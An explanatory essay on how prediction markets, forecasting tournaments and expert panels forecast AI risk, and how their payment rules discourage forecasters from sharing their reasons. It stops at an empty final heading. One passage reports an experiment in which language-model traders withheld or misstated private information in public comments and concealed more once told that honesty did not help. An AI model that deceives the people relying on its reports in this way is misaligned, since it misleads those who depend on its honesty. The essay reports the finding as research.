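# Betting markets, forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk: paying for accuracy and getting the reasons

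## Prices, scores and written reasons: three things a forecast can deliver

A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. Governments, companies and researchers gather these forecasts about elections, wars, epidemics and, in recent years, harm from artificial intelligence. Three arrangements are common. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a reader can take the price as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, also called a prediction poll, people give probabilities directly and the organisers score them once the outcome is clear. In an expert panel, the organisers survey a fixed group of people, chosen mainly for their knowledge, about their probabilities and reasons, and usually pay them a flat fee.

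Betting markets, forecasting tournaments and expert panels all produce a number, but they differ in how much people earn by being right and how much of their reasoning others see. These differences are connected, because someone who profits from knowing more than others earns less if she explains what she knows.

### One question, three kinds of answer

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its standing panel on AI how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a record of high accuracy) gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts and superforecasters also estimated that, if such an event happens,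 there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. The likely causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation less often. These causes would help a minister decide where to begin in a way that the probabilities alone would not, because different officials are responsible for regulating power grids and buying drones.

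A betting market produces a price. On Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, users bet on when AI will directly cause an incident that costs $1 billion or 100 lives, using points that they cannot cash in. In October 2025 the prices stood at 25% for an incident by the end of 2026 and 71% for one by the end of 2030. A real-money market also shows how much its users have traded. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reported. A health minister could see from the fall that traders had become less worried, but not which facts had reassured them.

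A tournament would give her an aggregate, a single forecast that the organisers make by combining many people's forecasts. She would also get any comments the forecasters chose to leave and a record of how earlier forecasts scored. Metaculus is a website that works this way. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares Metaculus and Manifold questions, reports that Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that before 2032 an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage.

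The answers seem to clash. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one chance in four gives about 15% by 2031, against 71% on Manifold and 80% on Metaculus for roughly the same years. The 15% is rough, because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. Some of the gap must come from wording. The panel's threshold for damage is a hundred times higher than the other two, which lowers its number, but its threshold for deaths is half as high, which raises it. Metaculus counts only cases in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly and excludes disasters that a person orders an AI to cause, which should lower its number. Since some of these differences widen the gap and others narrow it, a minister who had only the three numbers could not work out how much of the gap was real disagreement about AI.

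### How a question gets its answer

Resolution means deciding whether the forecast event happened, under rules fixed beforehand. The rules for AI harm need careful wording. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went viral, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, and a reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* asked whether that would count as damage. Manifold's rules exclude it because they count only direct damage. They also count each death as $10 million in damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. The question's creator judges whether the AI was "sufficiently advanced", so traders are forecasting that judgement as well as the behaviour of AI systems.

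Some questions about AI risk have already resolved. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters settled on a 1% chance, and the question resolved No in January 2025. The page shows three comments, so a tournament that invites reasons does not always collect many.

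### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot prove a 1% forecast right or wrong, but it can earn a score, and scores add up over many questions. The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and it squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the Metaculus question the sum is

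(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The original formula, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out, adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so the 99% that the forecasters gave to "no" enters as well:

(0.01 − 0)² + (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0002

on a scale that runs from 0 to 2. Had the disaster happened, the scores would have been 0.9801 and 1.9602. For a yes-or-no question the second scale always gives double the first. Both are in use, so a Brier score means little without its scale: a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 on one and 0.5 on the other. Brier gave an example from his own trade. On ten occasions, three of them rainy, a set of forecasts scored 0.19 on the scale of 0 to 2. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

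Brier's reason for proposing the score was that forecasters had learned to play to the older ones. They would hedge, or study the scoring system more closely than the weather. He wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true probability. A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. On the scale of 0 to 1, her expected score is

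*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She has no control over the last term, and the squared term vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. If the organisers penalised the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, honest reporting would no longer be the best strategy. A forecaster who believed 62% would do best to report 100%, and one who believed 35% would do best to report 0%. Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster who gave 0% to what then happened scores minus infinity. Its *Scores FAQ* also says that to maximise your score, you should "predict your true beliefs".

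### Incentive strength

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes, but it doesn't determine how much she gains from honesty or effort. Incentive strength is how much her reward changes when her forecast becomes more or less accurate. Suppose she believes an event has a 5% chance and carelessly reports 1%. A minister relying on her report would see one-fifth of the risk she believes exists. By the formula above, the error worsens her expected score by only 0.0016 points, and if she is paid a flat fee, she loses no money. By contrast, a trader who believes an event has a 62% chance, and can pay 35 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, expects to make 27 cents per contract before fees. The more contracts she buys, the more her accuracy is worth to her.

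According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, everyone agreed that Metaculus's scoring rule was proper, but critics objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast at all and how much work to put in. On many questions, a user could gain points even with a forecast that was as wrong as possible, so anyone who wanted points had a reason to forecast on every question, whether or not they had thought about it.

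### Auditing a forecast

A forecaster's rationale is the written reasons she gives for a probability. It is useful to outsiders mainly because it lets them audit the forecast, which means finding out which facts and assumptions drive it and then checking them.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published six forecasters' probabilities of a catastrophe from AI, which ranged from 1% to 40%, with an aggregate of 9.7%. One forecaster explained an estimate of 28% as the product of two others: about a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within ten years, and about a 70% chance that it would cause a million deaths if it arrived. A reader who accepts the second figure but puts the first at 10% gets 7%, and she knows exactly which figure she disputes. Another forecaster mentioned swinging between 0.2% and 20%, which is candid and useful as a warning but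 gives readers nothing to check. Samotsvety labelled the aggregate a geometric mean of the six probabilities, but that would be 8.7%. The published 9.7% comes from averaging the odds instead.

Auditing a forecast means verifying the evidence as well as seeing it. *LEAP* (2026) describes a forecasting system that uses large language models and displays each piece of evidence it retains and its contribution to the forecast. (The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also called LEAP, is unrelated.) The paper warns that the sources may be incomplete, biased or out of date and that the model may misread them, so someone still has to verify them. A human expert's rationale also needs to be verified.

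### Who runs the forecasts

Much of the evidence on tournaments comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it as one of five teams in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of members of the public answered about 500 questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014. IARPA dropped teams that missed its accuracy benchmarks, and after two years only Good Judgment remained (Entrepreneur, *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters*, 2021). The project ran play-money markets alongside its prediction polls. It coined the word "superforecasters" for the top 2% of its forecasters each season (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, *Crowd Prediction Systems*,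 2024). IARPA (2017) released a public data set of millions of the project's forecasts. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts.

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two big real-money markets. Their users bet against one another rather than against the house, and can close out a position at any time, according to Fortune. Kalshi has operated in the United States from the start, while Polymarket was long offshore and has been moving onshore, according to a later instalment of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Billions of dollars change hands on the two sites each month, but little of it is bet on AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) attributes roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume to sports and counts only dozens of AI markets across both sites, with $25 million traded on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Manifold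 is far smaller, but any user can open a market there, which partly explains why it has so many on AI catastrophe. Metaculus has collected forecasts on global risks, health and technology for more than ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, works mostly through panels and studies. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the project responds to a public debate full of bold claims about AI that rarely turn into forecasts precise enough to prove false. Sixty superforecasters, some of them veterans of the IARPA tournament, answer alongside the experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

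### Three yardsticks

The first criterion for comparing these arrangements is accuracy, which researchers measure by scoring forecasts on resolved questions. They often can't do this for AI risk. Unless the event in the 2050 question happens early, nobody can score the panel's 62% for another 24 years. Until then, the forecast's credibility has to rest on the forecasters' record on other questions and on their arguments.

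This is why the second yardstick, quality of reasoning, matters. A good rationale states its facts and assumptions clearly enough for a stranger to check, and its facts are correct. It can still accompany a poor forecast, and a well-calibrated forecaster can be bad at explaining her reasoning.

The third is usefulness to policymakers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They suggest this is partly because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They think officials also need to know whether experts who disagree are divided over facts, theoretical models or values. An accurate price can leave both needs unmet, and so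 can a page of good reasoning if it concerns something no government could influence.

Whether more accuracy must mean fewer written reasons is an empirical question. A trader's knowledge is worth money only while others lack it, so the more she is paid for accuracy, the more she has to lose by sharing her reasons. But writing reasons down may also make the forecast more accurate, because a forecaster who has to defend 62% on paper may notice that she cannot, and colleagues who read her reasons may correct them.

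## Why a trader stays silent before a trade and may talk after it

How much a trader gives up by explaining what she knows depends on how the market sets prices. Most markets use either an order book or an automated market maker.

### How knowledge becomes a price

An order book is a public list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays $100 if an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a power grid this year, and the last buyer paid $50. Other traders are offering ten contracts at $52, ten at $56 and ten at $60. A trader learns something that raises her estimate of the probability to 65%. She buys all thirty, since each costs less than the $65 she expects it to pay on average, and stops because the next offer is at $66. Traders who see the price climb to $60 suspect that someone has new information and raise their estimates. So her information affects the price even though she hasn't explained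 it to anyone. The Good Judgment Project ran order-book markets in its second and third seasons. Its traders could see the price history and the six best offers on each side, according to Atanasov and colleagues, and had to guess the rest.

An order book needs someone to take the other side of each trade. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, point to the "no-trade" theorems of economics. If all traders are rational, care only about expected profit and start from the same beliefs, and no outsider adds money, nobody trades, however much their private information differs. This is because a trader offered a contract at $52 should suspect that the seller knows it is worth less. Trading happens in actual markets because some people have other motives, such as entertainment, or are overconfident. When such people are present, a trader who alone has some information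 earns more by buying in small amounts, so that the price reflects it only gradually.

The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) so that traders would not have to wait for a counterparty. A program, the automated market maker, will always buy or sell, at a price that it computes from past purchases. Good Judgment used it in its third and fourth seasons. For a yes-or-no question the price of a "yes" share is

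$100 × e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought so far, and *b*, the liquidity parameter, determines how far a purchase moves the price. Good Judgment set *b* at 250 for every question, and its shares paid $100 in play money. Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are both zero and the price is $50. If someone buys 100 "yes" shares, e^(*y*/*b*) becomes e^0.4, or about 1.49, and the price rises to $100 × 1.49 ÷ 2.49, or $59.87. Since the price rises while she buys, she pays about $55 a share on average.

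The market maker expects to lose money, and a sponsor covers the loss. In a yes-or-no market that opens at $50, the market maker can lose at most $100 × *b* × ln 2, which is about $17,300 per question in Good Judgment's setting. Informed traders compete for this subsidy. Even a lone trader can earn part of it by moving the price to her own estimate, whereas in an order book she would have nobody to trade with.

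### What it costs to explain first

If the trader who believes 65% when the price is $50 will trade only once, she does best by buying until the price reaches $65, because every share up to that point costs less than she expects it to pay. She buys 154.76 shares (the formula allows fractions) for $8,917. She expects them to pay 154.76 × $65, or $10,059, for a profit of about $1,142.

Chen and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is her belief and *r* is the price she finds, as a probability, her expected profit is

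$100 × *b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))].

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For *p* = 0.65 and *r* = 0.5 it is 0.0457, and $25,000 × 0.0457 gives the same $1,142.

Now suppose she posts her evidence in the comments before she buys. Her readers find it fairly convincing and push the price to $60. With *r* = 0.6, the bracket shrinks to 0.0053 and her expected profit falls to about $132. The readers have closed ten of the fifteen points between the old price and her belief, but by her estimate they have taken $1,010, or 88%, of the profit, because profit grows roughly with the square of the gap. If they had believed her completely and moved the price to $65, her expected profit would be zero.

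All these sums are proportional to *b*. If the sponsor doubles it, the trader earns twice as much for correcting the price and loses twice as much by explaining herself first. A sponsor who adds money to attract better-informed traders therefore also raises the cost of writing a rationale before a trade.

The example assumes the trader cares only about expected profit. Her purchase would use nearly nine-tenths of the $10,000 in play money that Good Judgment gave each trader at the start. A more cautious trader would buy fewer shares and have less to lose by talking.

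### Talking one's book

Once she owns the shares, she may gain more from publicizing her evidence than from keeping it quiet. Suppose she buys quietly, moves the price to $65, and only then posts her evidence. Excited readers push the price to $80. She can now sell all her shares back to the market maker for about $11,520, some $2,600 more than she paid, and she keeps this profit whatever happens to the power grid. The profit is more than twice what she expected to make by waiting. She still puts the probability at 65%, so she is selling at a price her readers have pushed above her own estimate of the shares' value.

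In finance, arguing publicly for a position you already hold is called "talking your book". It does produce written reasons, some of them good. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, publish long, detailed reports on companies they have bet against. But the trader publishes her reasons after the trade and chooses them to favour her side. If she has bet on an attack and knows three facts that make it more likely and one that makes it less likely, she gains by posting only the three. A reader could check every fact in her post, find them all correct and still overestimate the probability.

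A trader's motive to talk up the price after buying depends on when she plans to sell. If she will hold her shares until resolution, she gains nothing from a higher price, because her payoff depends only on her shares and the outcome. Once she has finished trading, she can explain her reasoning without reducing that payoff. If she plans to sell early, she gains from any rise in the price before then. Few people who buy a contract on whether an AI catastrophe will happen before 2050 can intend to hold it until it resolves, so those who argue for their positions in such a market will often want to move the price.

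### When traders delay or bluff

Trades also reveal information, so a trader who expects to trade several times may want to disguise her bets as well as keep quiet. Chen and colleagues studied this in a small game under the LMSR in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and each has some private information about the outcome. The market maker pays only for the total move from the opening price to the final one. If the final price reflects everything the two traders know, their expected profits therefore add up to a constant, and Alice earns most by leaving Bob as little profit as possible.

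Whether a trader should bet honestly at once depends on how the traders' information is related. In one example, customers bet on whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials in a batch of products. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were poor. Alice and Bob each know whether their own product broke. Because both observations are clues to the quality of the same materials, the more Alice's bet reveals, the better everyone can guess what Bob has seen, and the less he can earn from it. Alice should therefore bet her true belief at once. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases honest betting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing only their own.

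In their second example, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the contract pays if both coins land heads. With fair coins the opening price is $25. Suppose Alice's coin lands tails, so she knows that the contract is worthless. With Good Judgment's *b* of 250, and ignoring its limit on funds, she has two options:

- She can bet honestly and drive the price to zero, for a certain profit of $7,192.
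- She can pretend to have heads and buy until the price is $50. The shares are worthless, so this costs her $10,137. If Bob has tails, he drives the price to zero and she has simply lost the money. If he has heads, he buys too and takes the price to $75, and Alice then drives it down to zero and makes $34,657.

Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff brings in $17,329 on average. Subtracting the initial loss leaves $7,192, the same as Alice earns by betting honestly. Bob stops at $75 because he knows Alice sometimes bluffs. In equilibrium, she pretends to have heads one third of the time when she has tails. If he always trusted her, he would go to $100, bluffing would pay far better than honesty, and she would bluff every time. Chen and colleagues worked this out for a simplified game in which Alice can only bet honestly or pretend to have heads, but they also prove more generally that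 honest betting is not an equilibrium when the traders' signals are independent in this way.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, found the general pattern behind the two examples. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when they are close together. Chen and Waggoner prove that if traders hold substitutes, in a strict sense they define, then in every equilibrium they rush to trade on what they know. If they hold complements, they wait as long as they can. A trader with a substitute has to use it before other trades reduce its value, while a trader with a complement wants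 others to reveal their information first. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains bluffing in a similar way, because when the first trader bets honestly, the second in effect sees both signals.

Questions about AI risk probably involve many complements. One person may know that a new model can find flaws in industrial control software, and another may know that grid operators have not updated theirs. Either fact alone would change a careful forecaster's estimate a little, and both together would change it a great deal. In a market, both people have a reason to wait, although a minister would want them to share what they know at once. A sponsor can't rely on market design to solve this. Chen and Waggoner looked for a way to choose the scoring so that any given set of signals would become substitutes, and their results were mostly negative. Chen and colleagues proposed a partial remedy: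 shrinking the payoff from later trades so that waiting and bluffing earn less.

### Why the price can still get there

Delay and bluffing slow the price's adjustment, but they need not make it wrong in the end. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proved that for a broad class of contracts, called separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value the traders would agree on if they pooled everything they know. It does so as trading nears its close, even if a few large traders behave strategically. A contract is separable if, roughly, whenever its value remains uncertain, at least one trader may have information that puts her estimate above or below the price. She can then make money by trading, and her trade moves the price.

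A contract that pays $100 if two fair coins match is not separable. Suppose Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Whatever they see, each thinks a match has a 50% chance, so neither has any reason to trade at $50. The price could stay there indefinitely, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. This example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Bob's coin were slightly biased, Alice's estimate would depend on what she saw, and her trade would reveal it. But Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a slight change in what traders privately know can also make a separable contract non-separable.

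The theorem describes where the price ends up as trading closes, but not how soon it gets close to that value. A market on an AI catastrophe before 2050 could satisfy the theorem by becoming accurate in 2049, but it would be of little use to anyone deciding on safety rules now. Ostrovsky also assumes that traders are fully rational and know how each other's information is structured.

### Two tests with comments

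The theory suggests that a comment box will achieve little, because comments add nothing to accuracy if prices already pool what traders know, and traders still have a reason to keep quiet if prices don't. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this with language models as traders. In each market, three models traded in a fixed order through the LMSR for three, six or nine rounds. Whether the contract paid depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a company's sales in one country would exceed a million. Galanis fixed the answers beforehand for each of four versions of the game, but a trader had to treat any answer it had not seen as equally likely to be yes or no. Each trader saw one answer, or two in the hardest version, and together the three always had enough information to work out whether the contract would pay. Traders could post public comments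 in about half the markets, and in every market each trader wrote private notes that only it would see in later rounds.

Galanis ran 4,076 markets. In the first 1,772, run in January 2026, allowing comments made no detectable difference to how close the final price came to the truth. With prices alone, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. One honest comment from each trader would have been enough to solve even the hardest version. But Galanis estimated a single effect of comments across all four versions, so a benefit limited to the hard ones would have been difficult to detect.

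The messages may explain why comments did not help. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40. Galanis also had another model judge whether each comment revealed what the trader had seen, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders hid the most in the first round. In theory, each trader should have become more honest at her last trade, because she had no later trades that honesty could hurt. But traders whose last turn came in rounds 4, 5, 7 or 8 became little or no more honest. Honesty rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when the trader in round 6 knew that she would trade again in round 9. Galanis concludes that the models responded to rounds whose numbers stood out and did not plan ahead. However, the same trader always had those three rounds, so her position in the order may also have mattered.

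In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the models the results of the earlier markets, including that comments had not improved accuracy. The models then hid more than before, and the gap between private and public messages grew by about 15 words. In April 2026, Galanis ran a last set of 576 markets with the strongest models of the time. They did better in the three easier versions, but reached the right answer in only 17% of the hardest markets, compared with 19% in January. Newer models have since come out and may do better. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to people, since the models were trading imaginary money and had been told to maximise it.

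The second test uses human comments from Polymarket, which puts a public comment thread beside each real-money market. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan, 2026) collected 63,720 comments from 79 non-political markets. A language model labelled each comment as for, against or neutral towards an outcome, and Sultan compared the labels with trading over six-hour periods. Opinion tended to turn before the price. In the day before the leading outcome lost its lead, comments leaned slightly against it, while at other times they leaned slightly in its favour. Sultan checked that this was not only due to close races by looking at periods when the price was more than 20 cents from even. Of the 27 markets with enough data, 23 showed the same pattern.

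The pattern was of little help in forecasting. Sultan built a model that predicted changes of leader from prices and trading. The leader changed after 172 of the 380 periods that the model rated most likely to precede a change. Adding the commenters' opinions raised the number to 178, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The results fit the idea that traders buy first and then talk the price up, but they fit equally well with people reading the same news and commenting before the price has fully moved. The study cannot separate these explanations because Sultan grouped comments by time period and did not match them to each commenter's trades. Sultan does not claim that comments cause price changes. The labels also record which side a commenter took but not the argument, which a policymaker would want to read.

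### What a correct price leaves out

A price of $65 is compatible with many different sets of facts. In *Collective Intelligence in Science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) imagine three possible explanations of a phenomenon, all equally likely at first. One expert has privately ruled out the second explanation, and another has ruled out the third. Both therefore give the first explanation, which is true, a probability of 50%. If they pooled their evidence, they could prove it. Suppose instead that they see only each other's probabilities and revise their own. If each assumes that the other has ruled out a different explanation, they reach 100%. If they assume that they have seen the same evidence, they stay at 50%, and if their assumption is halfway between, they settle at about 69%. An outsider who sees one of these numbers cannot tell which assumption produced it. Even if she sees the correct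 figure of 100%, she does not learn what the experts ruled out or how, so she cannot check their evidence or know which new finding should change her mind.

A change in price may also have no reason behind it. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in one group and lowered it by five in another, and they left the third alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A later experiment, in markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results. Markets with more traders and more comments were harder to shift. Comments may help traders notice when a price change has no reason behind it, although busy markets also differ from quiet ones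 in other ways.

The price can become much more accurate when traders share their information. Osipov and Osipov describe a laboratory experiment in which traders bet on the order in which three genes activate one another. The market failed to combine the traders' clues in half the cases when each trader kept her own private, but the final price matched the correct probability every time when everyone could see all the clues. However, the experimenters published the clues themselves, so they didn't have to get a trader to give up something valuable.

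Osipov and Osipov propose to solve that problem by using traders' wish to promote the positions they hold. They would attach a chat to a play-money market and let a random draw decide which side wins, with odds equal to the final price. A trader who has bought shares then profits if she can convince the others before the market closes, so she has a reason to publish her evidence, and the market can settle before anyone knows the real answer. They argue from a theoretical model that traders in such a market would share what they know and bet as though the real answer decided the payout. But the odds depend only on the closing price, so a false argument that convinces the other traders earns as much as a true one, and the design works only if those traders check what they read.

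## How tournaments and panels pay, and what that does to sharing

A trader keeps quiet because readers who believe her would take most of her profit. Removing the cash doesn't help if she still wants something else that depends on knowing more than others, such as a place on a leaderboard. In 2021 most Metaculus users were competing for points, yet Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that half of the site's top ten forecasters commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and only one commented on more than 21%. These figures don't prove that rivalry kept people quiet, since writing comments also takes time. But one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over the years, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share".

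Whether sharing costs a forecaster anything depends on the payment rule, and above all on whether she loses when a rival becomes more accurate.

### Prizes for the top ranks

Suppose two forecasters compete for one prize on whether an AI-driven cyberattack will shut down a power grid this year, and the better Brier score wins. One forecaster believes the chance is 80%, and her rival says 60%. If she reports her belief, she wins if the attack happens, so by her own estimate she has an 80% chance of the prize. But if she posts her evidence and forecast first, her rival can use them. If he copies her 80%, they tie, and a coin toss gives her a 50% chance. If he reports 81%, he wins if the attack happens, and her chance falls to 20%.

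A forecaster can sometimes raise her chance of winning a tournament by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever it does happen. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, while worsening her expected Brier score by only 0.0121 on a scale of 0 to 1. The organisers then receive the higher forecast from the person who thinks the event is less likely.

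To exaggerate well, she has to guess what her rivals will report, and serious competitors do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The organisers got a forecast designed to win, and some of his effort went into studying competitors instead of basketball.

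Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to measure how much forecasters can gain by distorting their answers. In one, a forecaster who knew the correct probability distribution for every question competed against 30 less accurate people. With only five questions, she reached the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from luck alone. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer gained her much less. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the people most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of the same skill did worst, behind even the unskilled. The simulations show which strategies work in small contests, but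 not how many people use them.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of forecasts is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they report honestly. But better methods of combining forecasts push the average towards 0% or 100% themselves, and they can take advantage of honest reports.

Organisers can require comments more easily than they can require useful ones. After a first round with little discussion, the organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress made each participant post at least three comments in later rounds. According to Sempere and Lawsen, participants still knew that sharing an insight would reduce their expected share of the $50,000 prize.

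### Metaculus's peer score

Metaculus now bases its tournament prizes on the peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus gives the formula as

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *g*),

where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened and *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave it. If she says 80%, the others all say 60% and the event happens, she earns 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.60), or about 29 points. If her comment first lifts the others to 75%, she earns 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.75), or about 6. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so her readers gain exactly the 23 or so points that she gives up.

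She loses an even larger share of her expected score. If the event does not happen, she scores −69 when the others said 60% and −22 when they said 75%. If we weight the outcomes by her own belief of 80%, her comment cuts her expected score from 9.2 points to 0.7, or by 92%. The expected peer score is 100 times the relative entropy between her forecast and the others', and relative entropy also determines a trader's expected profit under the LMSR. So someone playing for points on Metaculus who explains herself first loses the same share of her expected score as a trader who does so loses of her expected profit.

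She can reduce the loss by waiting, because Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. If she waits until halfway through to comment, she earns about 18 points instead of 6 when the event happens. Some questions use a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the site reveals the community's aggregate. After that moment, she can explain her forecast without losing points on the question. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) used a similar rule, sharing $10,000 among contestants based on their forecasts standing on 17 January. After that date, contestants could share their reasons without risking the prize, but they could no longer win money by updating their forecasts in response to news.

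A forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of her total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying in proportion to the unsquared total would have given everyone a very small share. When the site applied the squared rule to past tournaments, the best forecaster got 21% of the money on average and the top ten got 73%. Squaring strengthens the incentive to be accurate, since someone with twice her rival's total earns four times as much, but it also means she loses more prize money for each point she gives away.

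Squaring a forecaster's total score also gives her a slight reason to gamble. The average of the squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so she can gain by making her total less predictable. As independent questions are added, the variance grows in proportion to their number, but the squared average grows with the square of that number, so gambling matters less. Metaculus therefore calls the rule "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. Questions about AI risk may not be independent enough, because one disaster could resolve several at once, but Metaculus can give closely related questions less weight.

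A question on whether an AI disaster will happen before 2032 can resolve Yes on any day, but No only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen showed that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, rewarded exaggeration on such questions because it averaged Brier scores only over the days before resolution. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and cannot happen after that, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster got the best expected score by saying 74% for those two weeks. If the event happened, her high forecast made up her whole score, and if it didn't, the forecast counted for only two weeks in 52. Metaculus avoids this by counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but other participants had voted to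 keep the rule.

Metaculus partly compensates forecasters for sharing by paying for comments. The Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year, set aside $1,500 of its $5,000 pool for the ten best comments, with prizes from $300 down to $100. The judges look for clear reasoning, new information and comments that changed readers' minds, and a comment can win even if it points in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster is on course for 600 peer points and 21% of the other $3,500, which is $735. If she posts a convincing comment that lowers her score by 22 points, her prize would fall by roughly $45. She would need close to an even chance of winning a $100 comment prize to make up for that. A good writer may have that chance, since forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap* counted only four or five serious competitors for the comment prizes in summer 2025.

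In another contest, which Metaculus ran with RAND, only registered university students could win comment prizes, up to $1,600 each. Metaculus also ran a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, with a $58,000 pool, and required every bot to post its reasoning with each forecast.

### Team scores at the Good Judgment Project

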